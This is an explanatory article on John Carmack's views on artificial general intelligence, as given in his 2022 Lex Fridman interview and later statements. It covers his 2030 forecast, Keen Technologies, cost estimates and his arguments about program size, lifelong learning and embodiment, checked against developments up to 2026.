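# John Carmack on artificial general intelligence in his 2022 Lex Fridman interview

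## How Carmack came to work on AGI, and what the interview covered

John Carmack is an American programmer who co-founded the game studio id Software in 1991 and was lead programmer of Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake. From 2000 to 2013 he ran Armadillo Aerospace, a small Texas company that worked on suborbital rockets. In 2013 he became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality firm that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion the next year. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a long-form interview podcast, released his conversation with Carmack as episode 309 on 4 August 2022. Much of it covers games, programming and virtual reality. About 47 minutes near the end cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks people can.

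The audio of episode *#309* of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2022) lasts 5 hours, 22 minutes and 51 seconds, and Fridman introduced the conversation as the show's longest so far. The outline on the podcast's page for the episode places the AGI discussion between 4:10:39 and 4:57:51. The video is about eight minutes shorter, so the same passage runs from roughly 4:02:47 to 4:49:59. The summary below uses video times.

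| Video time | Subject |
|---|---|
| 4:02:56 | Nuclear fission or AGI, and what one person could do |
| 4:06:07 | The forecast for 2030 |
| 4:12:54 | What the AI of 2022 lacked |
| 4:18:58 | Whether AGI needs a body |
| 4:25:40 | What AGI would cost to run |
| 4:30:02 | Consciousness |
| 4:34:41 | Ethics, safety and fast takeoff |
| 4:40:18 | Carmack's own plans and company |

Anyone quoting the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Carmack* should check the recording, because the transcripts are machine-made. One service's transcript of the video has "opening eye" for OpenAI, and a second transcript has Fridman presenting the "Lux Readman podcast".

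Carmack's working idea of AGI was a practical one. He pictured "universal remote workers", programs that could do any job a person does through a computer, and that a customer could call up by the handful for a day's work and meet on Zoom. The opposite of this is narrow AI, a system trained for one task whose success a formula can score. That formula is the loss function. The University of Virginia's *Machine Learning is Calculus Plus Linear Algebra* writes it, in essence, as

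L(f) = Σ |f(x), y| + λ r(f)

Here f is the model being tested, x is an input and y is the right answer for it. The term |f(x), y| measures how far the model's answer is from the right one, and the sum covers all the training examples. The last term, weighted by a small number λ, sets a preference among models before any data come in. Training searches for the f that minimizes L.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting. Instead of the table of right answers, it gets a reward, a number such as a video game score that it learns to increase. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw game images and good at doing many simple calculations at once. Carmack told Fridman that AI already had "superhuman capabilities on any narrow thing that we can formalize". His example of something nobody could formalize was a strategy meeting, where it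 is hard to say what the right answer is.

### From a week of neural networks to a job pitch

Carmack came to AI late. Fridman first invited him onto the podcast about four years before they recorded the interview. Carmack said then that he knew nothing about modern AI, and offered to talk about machine perception, which he used in headsets.

Around the same time, he took a week away from Oculus to write neural networks from scratch. BSD Now's *VLAN-Zezes-ki in Hardware* (2018) reproduces the account he posted afterwards. He wrote that he had avoided neural networks until then, partly because deep learning was so fashionable that it made him contrarian. He printed some old papers by Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, and also watched Stanford lectures on YouTube. He twice implemented backpropagation incorrectly. This procedure works out how much each connection in a network contributed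 to the error, so that training can adjust it. He found his mistakes by computing the same quantities a slower way and comparing the results. The faulty versions often still learned something, because an adjustment helps as long as it is mostly in the right direction.

His finished network had one hidden layer of 100 units. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it misread about 2 percent of the test images, where LeCun's 1998 paper had reported about 3 percent for wider and deeper networks of the same basic kind. Carmack put the gain down to a few later refinements, and remarked that breakthroughs in the field often come to "just a few lines of code". The remark matters for what followed, because the belief that AGI would be a small program became the centre of his case for working on it. (He told Fridman that he had written the networks in C. The post from the time has C++, with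 a note that plain C would have been the better choice, and it is the safer source.)

The post ends with Carmack hoping for a chance to use the new skill at work, and it doesn't mention AGI. Carmack says he changed direction after an approach from OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a founder of OpenAI, invited him to a weekend gathering in Colorado, though Carmack normally avoids such events. In *YC 120*, Altman (2019) had announced the gathering for 26 to 28 April of that year, with about 100 promising people and 20 already at the top of their fields. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, published in 2023, Carmack described the weekend as an ambush, because Altman had brought Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leaders, to talk him into a job. They wanted him mainly to make systems run faster.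 He did not take the job, but was flattered that people he regarded as the leaders of the field thought him worth the effort.

Carmack asked Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list, and has given two versions of what Sutskever promised. He told Fridman it was a binder of papers that would cover 80 percent of what most machine learning researchers work on. He told Dallas Innovates it was about 40 papers that would cover 90 percent of "what matters today". Both percentages are recollections of a casual remark, not measurements. The versions agree that a good engineer could catch up with current work in the field by reading a few dozen papers closely. Carmack says he read them all several times and then began running his own experiments.

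His public statements on AGI also date from 2019. UploadVR's *The 5 Most Interesting Things John Carmack Told Joe Rogan* transcribes a passage from another podcast in which he said clear signs of AGI might appear "maybe as soon as a decade from now". He granted that most scientists in the field expected it to take at least a few decades. He thought AGI was possible because he is a "strict materialist". If a mind is only a body at work, he reasoned, a computer can in principle simulate it.

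On 13 November he announced, in a post that Road to VR printed in full, that he was cutting his job at Oculus back to "consulting CTO" and would spend the rest of his time on AGI. He wrote that he had always had at least a vague "line of sight" to the solution in games, rockets and virtual reality, and that before he got too old he wanted to try a problem where he had none. He thought AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference, so "by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic" he ought to work on it. Engadget's *John Carmack takes a step back at Oculus* (2019) also included a tweet in which he recalled Elon Musk's comparison of AGI to "summoning the demon" and said it would be poetic if he could make a dent.

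Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment whose name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as a commenter noted in the LessWrong thread *John Carmack working on AGI*. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is big enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an expected value greater than the wallet's contents. Philosophers use the case to show that something has gone wrong in the reasoning, so it is odd to cite it in one's own favour. It also does not quite fit, because a "non-negligible" chance at a very large prize is an ordinary long shot of the sort venture investors regularly take.

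### Fission or AGI

The only other project Carmack seriously considered was cheap nuclear fission, and he spent several minutes of the interview arguing for it. He said that the physics has not changed and that the reasons reactors are expensive are not fundamental. Fusion needs enormously complicated machinery just to make something hot, whereas in fission "you put these 2 rocks together and they get hot all by themselves". Fuel makes up a couple of percent of the cost of the electricity. A plant that used its fuel five times less efficiently would raise that to perhaps 10 percent of the old price, but its electricity would still be cheaper if the rest of the plant were much cheaper to build.

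The kind of work put him off. A fission company would have to be about as big as SpaceX was at the start. It would involve politics and "cross functional stuff that I don't love", and as the 2019 post pointed out, nobody can build reactors from home.

Carmack called AGI "the highest leverage moment for potentially a single individual", perhaps in the history of the world. He thought the code would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person can write, and that fewer than six important ideas were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He told Dallas Innovates that the Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in the rest of their life.

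Carmack also worked alone because he wanted to explore a different direction from the big laboratories. He thought they hired from the same pool and did such similar work that each could reproduce another's result within a month or two. He compared himself to one of the several random starting points that researchers often use when training a network, in case one leads to a dead end. The industry might well be heading the right way, he said, but since nobody knew, someone should be looking elsewhere. He thought his background in systems engineering might help with that, but admitted that it also left him with "huge blind spots".

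This is a reasonable case for having some outsiders in the field, but a weaker one for expecting an outsider to win. A short program is quick to type, but it may take many failed experiments to work out what to type. Carmack also estimated that a human-level system would need thousands of GPUs to run, which is beyond what one person could manage at home. He conceded much of this to Dallas Innovates, saying that "the smart money" was still on a team of researchers and that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

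### From gentleman scientist to Keen Technologies

For more than two years Carmack paid for everything himself. He called this the "Victorian gentleman scientist" style, after the wealthy amateurs who did research at their own expense. In the 2019 post he said he was drafting his son into the work. He told Fridman he was surprised there weren't a dozen other technical people with money and an interest in what might be the biggest point of leverage in history.

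The arrangement did not suit him as well as he had hoped. He said he could spend a million dollars a year for the rest of his life without noticing, which left him free to "meander" from one curious thing to the next. He was supposed to give Meta one day a week but was checking its internal message boards every day. He had an account for renting GPUs from Google but hardly used it, which he could not justify because the sums were small. So he bought a DGX Station, a GPU workstation made by Nvidia, for a quarter of a million dollars and put it where he would see it. If its fans were not running, he was not using it properly. This got him to use the machine. He had expected to write finely tuned low-level code for it, but 90 percent of what he did was run four copies of an experiment with different settings.

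Carmack used the same trick on a larger scale by taking investors' money. He said he had "an overactive sense of responsibility about other people's money", and that he had pushed so hard at Meta because he did not want Mark Zuckerberg's investment in Oculus to have been a waste. At 4:40:18 he told Fridman he had signed a term sheet, the outline agreement for an investment, "literally just this week".

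The company was Keen Technologies, and the sum, which became public later that month, was $20 million. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) reported that Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the entrepreneur Daniel Gross led the round. Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory also put money in, and Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), from a Canadian AI institute, adds the chip designer Jim Keller. Carmack tweeted that he could have written the cheque himself but that other people's money brought more discipline. (The 2022 article also credits him with saying that AGI would "change the course of human history". Fridman said that, at 4:02:34.)

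Carmack told Fridman that he and Keen's investors had discussed the company as a "low probability long-term bet" with "unknown unknowns in the way". He told Dallas Innovates that it probably would not succeed, that it had no near-term business, and that he meant to make the $20 million last instead of spending it in two years. He had turned down a former Oculus partner's plan for a company that would generate game content with AI, which he considered an almost certain billion-dollar business. He reasoned that AGI was worth trillions, so "a couple percent chance" was not a bad bet.

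Two percent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times what the investors put in. But that return depends on whoever finds the missing ideas keeping most of their value, which is hard to reconcile with Carmack's other beliefs. If each idea fits on an envelope and every large laboratory can copy a result within a month or two, the finder may not stay ahead for long.

At first Carmack still spent about a fifth of his time on Meta. He resigned on 16 December 2022, and his farewell note leaked. Mollman (2022), in *Tech titan John Carmack leaves Meta as doubts swirl*, quotes his complaint that the company was working at "half the effectiveness that would make me happy". The Block's *Meta loses virtual reality virtuoso John Carmack* (2022) quotes him as saying, "I wearied of the fight and have my own startup to run." He tweeted that he was now "all in" on AGI at Keen. Amii's *Keen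 Technologies Research Directions* (2025) reports that by 2025 he was teaching a robot to play a real Atari console.

Carmack therefore had a financial interest in the subject when Fridman interviewed him. Keen is worth more if AGI is achievable, and more still if a small team can achieve it, and he argued for both. He had already spoken of clear signs of AGI within a decade in 2019, three years before he took outside investment. By his own account, he put the chance of "signs of life" by 2030 at 50 percent while he was still funding the work himself, and at 55 or 60 percent in the week of the term sheet.

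## The forecast of "signs of life" by 2030

Carmack told Fridman at 4:06:07 that a couple of years earlier he had given even odds that "signs of life of AGI" would exist somewhere in 2030. He thought he might now be at "55, 60%", because he felt "a little sense of acceleration". "Somewhere" means any laboratory in the world, so the forecast could come true even if Keen failed completely. He was not very attached to the exact figure. A few minutes earlier, while talking about self-driving cars, he had put the chance of the same event at 50 percent.

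### The toddler test

Carmack's example of "signs of life" was a "learning disabled toddler", a program that could engage with a favourite TV show and video game as a small child with serious learning difficulties does, and that people could train "in some appreciably human-like way". He set the bar this low because he thought that once such a learner existed, the rest would be routine ("I think that it's gonna be a done deal").

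His reason was that engineers can copy a program and return it to an earlier state, which no teacher can do with a child. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether blocks or songs are better for teaching counting. She needs two groups of children, the groups will differ, and she can't undo a bad year. Engineers can save a program's state, teach one copy with blocks and another with songs, and keep the one that did better. If both go wrong, they can return to the saved state and try something else. Carmack expected "an army of engineers", cognitive scientists and education specialists to find "a golden path through a curriculum" in this way, and every later copy could start with that curriculum already learned.

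This argument has a gap, because trying out curricula finds the best education for a given learner but doesn't show that there is no limit to what that learner can learn. A human toddler becomes an adult partly because the brain keeps developing, and a program that behaves like a toddler might stay at that level however well people teach it. Engineers could also enlarge the program, which would help if its size was the obstacle.

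Carmack himself said there isn't far to go. He thinks animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than people like to think, and that human culture and animals' lack of speech make the gap look wider than it is. He had tried to persuade Elon Musk to give a pig at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, a human voice box so that it could start learning words. His view is reasonable for brains, but he gave no evidence that it also applies to programs.

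### Where the number came from

Carmack based his 2030 forecast on the field's recent progress. Eight years before the interview, he said, the field had "just gotten Resnets probably". (Residual networks, which made much deeper image-recognition systems practical to train, appeared at the end of 2015, closer to seven years before.) He looked at the "amazing magical things" that had happened since, projected another eight years of similar progress, and thought there was about an even chance that signs of life would appear in that time.

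This gives a rate of progress, but nobody in 2022 knew how much progress a toddler-like learner would take. Eight more good years might have been plenty or nowhere near enough. A figure close to 50 percent at least reflects that uncertainty.

Another reason he gave was that specialists usually underestimate progress in their own field, because each thinks of the problems they face and forgets the thousands of other people working on them. He also said that experts' estimates of the time until AGI were getting shorter. Ten years earlier, he said, a fair number of experts would have called AGI impossible or centuries away, and the median guess would have been 50 to 70 years.

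Surveys support only part of this. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, and the median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050, sooner than Carmack remembered. Katja Grace and colleagues later asked researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for an even chance was 2061 in their 2016 survey and about 2060 in their 2022 survey, so the expected wait had shortened mainly because six years had passed.

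The drop came after Carmack spoke. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that the median had moved to 2047 in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. So Carmack was right about the trend before the surveys showed it. But these surveys asked about AI far more capable than a toddler, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of all occupations instead, the median was 2116.

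### How the milestone moved

In the 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, Carmack said "maybe a 60% chance in 2030" and 95 percent by 2050. Both figures roughly match a steady chance of about 11 percent a year from the start of 2023, which gives 60 percent by the end of 2030 and 96 percent by the end of 2050. He seems to have had no particular reason to expect the breakthrough in 2030 rather than 2028 or 2034, and in the same interview he called it "very likely" in the 2030s.

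The description of the milestone changed more than the number. Carmack now described a being "that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious" and that was "sort of on the same level" as humans, though it need not have much economic effect yet. Later in the interview he went back to the toddler, which was conscious but "can't even do multiplication". He gave one probability for both, although matching a toddler and being on a level with humans are different milestones. The new wording also required most people to recognize the machine as conscious, which the 2022 test did not.

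In September 2023 Keen brought in Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Amii announced that he and Carmack were focused on "developing a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including documenting "AGI signs of life". This was a research goal with no probability attached. Some press coverage went further. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* used "fully realized in 2030" in its headline and reported that Carmack thought AGI "likely to be realized around the year 2030", although Sutton's remark about 2030 in the same article concerns only a prototype showing signs of life. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) likewise described a quest to develop AGI itself by that year.

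At that event, TweakTown reports, Sutton called AGI feasible with current techniques, while Thubron, in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, reports that he called it infeasible with them. Both quote Carmack as saying that "something really big and important" was six to eight years from being publicly visible. That means 2029 to 2031, which is close to what he told Fridman.

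Earlier coverage also misstated Carmack's forecast. A blurb in Dallas Innovates said he believed AGI would "hit the market in less than a decade", and Futurism said he believed humanity was "on the cusp" of it. His 2022 wording is a better basis for judging his forecast than the headlines.

### What a remote worker would cost

Carmack expected that teaching would turn a toddler-level AI into a universal remote worker. He told Fridman that one might cost roughly "$1,000 an hour" at first, which only a business would pay, perhaps for help with a strategic decision. He was "completely confident" that cost performance would improve another thousandfold over "the next couple decades". At a dollar an hour, he said, he would want "an entourage of AIs" following him around.

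Over 20 years a factor of 1,000 works out as

1,000^(1/20) ≈ 1.41

so a dollar buys about 41 percent more each year, and the price falls by about 29 percent a year.

Carmack didn't say whether the starting price of $1,000 an hour would rent the whole cluster or a single AI worker. He guessed that the thousands of GPUs needed for one human-level AI might run "a clan of 128" at the same time, because the hardware can fetch the model's weights from memory once and use them for many conversations. At $1,000 an hour for the cluster, each of the 128 workers would cost about $8 an hour, while at $1,000 per worker the cluster would bring in $128,000 an hour.

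Prices for existing AI have fallen much faster than this. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) puts the fall at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At 13-fold a year, a factor of 1,000 takes

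ln 1,000 / ln 13 ≈ 2.7 years

Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Carmack discussed the cost of "AGI-type calculations" and expected the gains to come from chip packaging and better hardware trade-offs. Epoch's figure includes anything that makes a score cheaper to reach, such as small new models that match large old ones. Roodman and Bye say that AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than computing has. Cheaper computing alone would take about 16 years to supply the factor of 1,000, which is close to Carmack's couple of decades. His estimate looks sound for hardware but leaves out the larger effect of improvements in the models.

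Epoch's rate still doesn't predict anyone's hourly bill. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the analysis tracks the cost of models that meet a set level of performance, not an average price. Customers often switch to a newer, more expensive model instead of keeping the savings. Unlike answering an exam question, remote work also requires a model to keep track of a job for hours and notice its own mistakes.

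### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Judged by the paid computer work it can do, AI has come a long way towards matching a remote worker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

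These tasks cover only part of office work, though. METR (2026) quotes an earlier description of its task suite as covering skills "required for research or software engineering". An AI worker that fails half the time also needs someone to check its results.

The models do worse when the answer is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two real research questions on which the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both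 results. Carmack had this weakness in mind when he gave his example of the strategy meeting.

The childlike-learning reading is harder to judge. The most relevant test is probably ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Working out a strange game by playing it is something Carmack's toddler was supposed to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

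Someone could argue that the forecast has already come true. Carmack predicted only signs of life, at the level of a struggling small child. Today's models hold conversations, learn new rules from a few examples and do work that would take a professional days. Engineers routinely copy them, roll them back and test versions against each other, the process Carmack expected would make the remaining progress assured.

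The reply is that Carmack wanted a particular kind of learner, and high scores don't show how a system learns. Today's models do most of their learning before release, and researchers dispute whether what they learn afterwards counts as the lifelong learning he had in mind. Carmack also anticipated the problem, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that there would be an equivalent of "the doom version" of AGI, which would be "all smoke and mirrors" and still enormously useful. Doom looked three-dimensional, but its maps were two-dimensional underneath, so no room could sit above another. On that view, a program can do a great deal of paid work without counting as a sign of life.

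Since the interview, Carmack has not treated language models as the answer. Weights & Biases' *John Carmack on the Future of AI* summarizes a May 2025 talk in which he distanced himself from them and focused on learning, memory and adaptability. Fortune (2025) reported that Sutton had called language models a "dead end", and that Andrej Karpathy, an early leader at OpenAI, thought AGI was about a decade away. Karpathy's estimate carries less weight now because it predates the developments of 2026. Sutton's objection is harder to discount because it concerns how the models learn rather than how well they score.

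Judged by Carmack's 2022 wording, "not yet" is the better answer to whether AI has shown "signs of life", though ARC-AGI-3 has made that answer much harder to defend than it was in early 2026. Carmack expected AI to reach the level of a toddler before it could do the job of a remote worker. The industry is now building something like the remote worker, but has not agreed that AI ever reached the toddler stage.

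The forecast is also arguably impossible to score, because Carmack named no test or judge, and "appreciably human-like" leaves room for almost any verdict. The 2023 version is even harder to score because it depends on what most people would call conscious. Carmack knew how much precise terms matter, but he never tested the AGI forecast with a bet, as he had done with a forecast about Mars. In the same interview, he described a dinner at which most of a room full of brilliant people expected humans on Mars by 2030. When he offered to bet $10,000 against it, they began counting launch windows and asking for 2032 instead.

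### The robotaxi bet

Shortly before the interview, Carmack bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that completely autonomous cars would be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a post on Atwood's blog, sets out the terms. The cars must be available in at least one of the ten most populous American cities and meet Level 5 of SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation. Atwood describes Level 5 as performing all driving tasks under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. The passenger only picks a destination. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Freethink's *Oculus exec bets $10,000 we'll have fully autonomous cars by 2030* quotes Carmack's tweet, which also specifies Level 5.

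Carmack thought self-driving cars were a safer bet than Mars because a dozen credible companies were working on them, so success didn't depend on one man's determination. He conceded that handling rare, odd situations on the road might require full AGI, and joked that in that case one could put the AGI through driver's ed.

Self-driving cars have not needed AGI. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying passengers without drivers in 14 cities. Six of them are among the ten most populous in the US: Los Angeles, Phoenix, Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and San Diego. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). New York is still closed to Waymo,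 and *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes this to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions, not the technology.

Self-driving cars still do not meet the "all conditions" part of Carmack's prediction. Waymo's cars operate only in mapped service areas, while Level 5 allows no such limits. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg figures that put the Houston service area at 130 square kilometres, or about 50 of the city's roughly 640 square miles. Waymo keeps enlarging these areas, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes one week's additions in October. Weather is the other limit. Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow.

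Carmack told Fridman that people had "nitpicked" the Level 5 clause, and that he and Atwood knew what they meant. He said the question was whether people would be riding in robotaxis in major cities "just like you take an Uber now". People already do so in parts of six of the ten cities, three years before the deadline, but Atwood is still winning on the terms he published.

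## How Carmack thought AGI would learn, and why consciousness did not matter

Carmack's forecast rested on his belief that AGI needed only tens of thousands of lines of code and fewer than six new insights. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was "not a madman" for expecting such a short program. The program would not be intelligent when first switched on, and would need GPUs, a great deal of data and then an education.

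Carmack also expected the insights to be old. Fridman read out Carmack's earlier prediction that in hindsight people would find "clear antecedents" of all the remaining steps in existing papers. Carmack explained that researchers in the 1990s and before had dropped clever ideas because they could only try them "with 12 neurons". There are precedents for old ideas becoming useful later. The Atari-playing robot that Keen later built learns with convolutional layers, which its designers credit to a 1989 paper, and with a 1988 method of counting delayed rewards. But the prediction is hard to disprove, because almost any new idea resembles something in a large enough collection of papers.

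Carmack didn't derive the number six from anything. He saw that "a handful of relatively simple ideas" had driven the previous decade and supposed that the rest of the way would be similar. One of the missing ideas, he suggested, might be a "master reward", whatever makes a creature curious and sets it goals beyond the task in front of it. (The machine transcript has him doubting this, but the rest of the passage points the other way.)

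### The argument from DNA

In 2023 he gave Dallas Innovates a biological argument about the size of the program. A person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information. He put the brain's share at about 40 megabytes and said that even this is "not tightly coded". If that is enough to produce human intelligence, the instructions for it must be short.

The first figure is right. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and since there are four kinds of letter, each takes two bits:

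3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 775 million bytes

The 40 megabytes also cannot hold a wiring diagram of the brain. Carmack cited estimates of up to 100 trillion connections in the brain, or about 300,000 for every bit. The genes must instead hold rules for growing a brain and letting it adjust, which is the kind of recipe Carmack had in mind.

The argument doesn't support an estimate as low as tens of thousands of lines, though. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes of source code is a million lines, while 30,000 lines is only 1.2 megabytes. To close the gap, about 97 percent of the brain's share would have to be padding or have nothing to do with intelligence. That could be true, but Carmack's only support for it was his remark about loose coding. DNA also relies heavily on the chemistry of the living cell around it, much as a short program calls on large libraries. And evolution took hundreds of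 millions of years to produce the recipe, however short it is.

AI programs themselves are better evidence. Carmack said that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines, on top of much larger supporting software. Andrej Karpathy has since published a cleaner example, a small but complete imitation of ChatGPT that takes around 8,000 lines for everything from training to the web page (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a tiny language model in 200 lines with no outside libraries, and he wrote that "everything else is just efficiency".

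Nanochat needs much more than its code. By default it trains first on about 24 gigabytes of text, about 75,000 times the size of the code, assuming 40 characters a line. Four hours of training on eight rented GPUs costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a basic conversation. When Willison asked one copy about dogs, it replied as if it were a vet who had worked with over 1,000 of them. Twelve hours of training produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. So Carmack was right that the program can be short, but most of the model's ability comes from data and computing, which he did say AGI would need "at massive scale".

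### Gato and the missing "being"

Carmack admired recent work at DeepMind and OpenAI, but at 4:12:54 he described their models as essentially feedforward, meaning that signals travel once from input to output: "You push something in, something comes out on the end." He called the brain a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, and said it is always generating the next action. The models were "not close to a being", by which he meant something that learns throughout its life, remembers, and isn't built for any particular task. For any job with a clear score, he thought a narrow system would almost certainly be cheaper to train and run.

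His example was Gato, a single network that DeepMind had presented that May. It played Atari games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Carmack called it amazing, but said there was "some smoke and mirrors going on". DeepMind had trained separate reinforcement-learning systems to play the games, recorded them, and trained Gato to imitate the recordings, so Gato had not learned the games by playing them. Those systems had learned from a reward that somebody had coded by hand for each game. Gato had no interest of its own that would lead it to choose Atari over other things to do.

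The criticism is fair, and he later raised a more damaging one in the slides for his May 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*. He noted that training on a new game from scratch worked better than adapting Gato to it, because what Gato had learned from earlier games got in the way, a problem called negative transfer. A person with years of practice at other games, by contrast, does not "play like an idiot at the start" of a new one.

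Carmack also gave the case against his own view: "Everything is an interpolation problem if you have enough data." Interpolating means estimating a value between known ones. If Tesla's cars record enough driving, almost any situation will fall between situations already in the data, and driving will not require AGI. He thought this might work for cars but doubted it would work for the strategy meeting, where nobody can write down a loss function.

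Language models have weakened that distinction, because a network can sometimes learn a task that has no loss function of its own by training on a different task that has one. Nobody has a formula for a good conversation either, but training a network to predict the next word and then adjusting it with people's ratings produced one that converses well.

### Whether today's models keep what they learn

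Carmack's complaint has held up best on lifelong learning. In an October 2025 interview quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy said of AI agents, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Sutton made the same complaint about large language models in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with two former Keen researchers. He said that they talk to people all day and "the weights never change". The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what a model has learned.

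Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that assistants store memories about their users and learn from their input. Javed agreed that a model can use new text in its input, but said it must also be able to change its weights. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. He regarded this relearning as a deeper change than reading a note.

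There are partial exceptions. Huang raised the autocomplete model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Javed accepted it as an example of continual learning and thought Composer, another Cursor model, was a second. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. That improves the shared model, but a single user can't teach a private copy something specific.

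Cursor needs the batch because of catastrophic forgetting. New lessons change weights that also store old ones, so a network that learns from one example at a time can lose what it learned earlier. Sutton called this "totally curable". His method gives every weight its own step size, so that most barely move when a new example arrives, and keeps adding new random units so that the network can keep learning new things. Javed added that developers could not apply these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton's claim is best read as a founder's prediction, since both men were starting a company to do this and Sutton said he had talked to the hosts about investing that day.

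Lasting learning matters less to current performance than Carmack probably expected. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it. But it will not get better from one game to the next unless it saves notes or its developers retrain it.

### Why Carmack did not want a body

Fridman asked at 4:18:30 whether AGI would need a body, and Carmack said clearly that it would not. He had spent most of his career on simulated worlds and believed that one could supply "much of the value" of the real environment. He called working with physical objects in real time "an enormous handicap". He had learned this from rockets, where everything fails and a part that came out right four times may come out differently on the fifth. He said that anyone who made embodiment a cornerstone was tying "a huge weight to their ankles", and he would almost count them out of the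 race. He was surprised that Elon Musk was so keen on humanoid robots. Robot bodies would be enormously valuable once AGI existed, he said, but would not help anyone develop it.

Carmack kept debating with himself whether a young AI needed a simulated body. It could learn from a video feed sent straight to its inputs, or it could watch *Sesame Street* on a virtual television in a virtual room. He thought the direct feed might be enough for the first signs of life, but the room would probably help later with "human emotional connection". He insisted that the system be able to run in real time, at about 30 frames a second, even if that took a data centre. AIs had to be able to socialize with each other and with people, including a child-development specialist who would praise and scold them as they explored.

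Fridman raised two objections. The first was Musk's view, as Fridman described it, that driving and handling objects are both largely perception and action, so much the same learning process could serve both. Fridman didn't simply endorse this view, and said he argued with Musk about it. The second was his own view that an embodied robot has "a certain magic", and that people must be convinced before they will welcome AI into their lives. Carmack granted that a robot might finally convince them, but he didn't much care. He expected some business to try AI workers, and others to copy it if it made money.

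Simulated worlds have improved since then. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS keynote, describes a model that turns a text prompt into a world users can explore at 24 frames a second, close to Carmack's 30. But the worlds stay consistent for only minutes, and Carmack wanted one where an AGI could spend its childhood.

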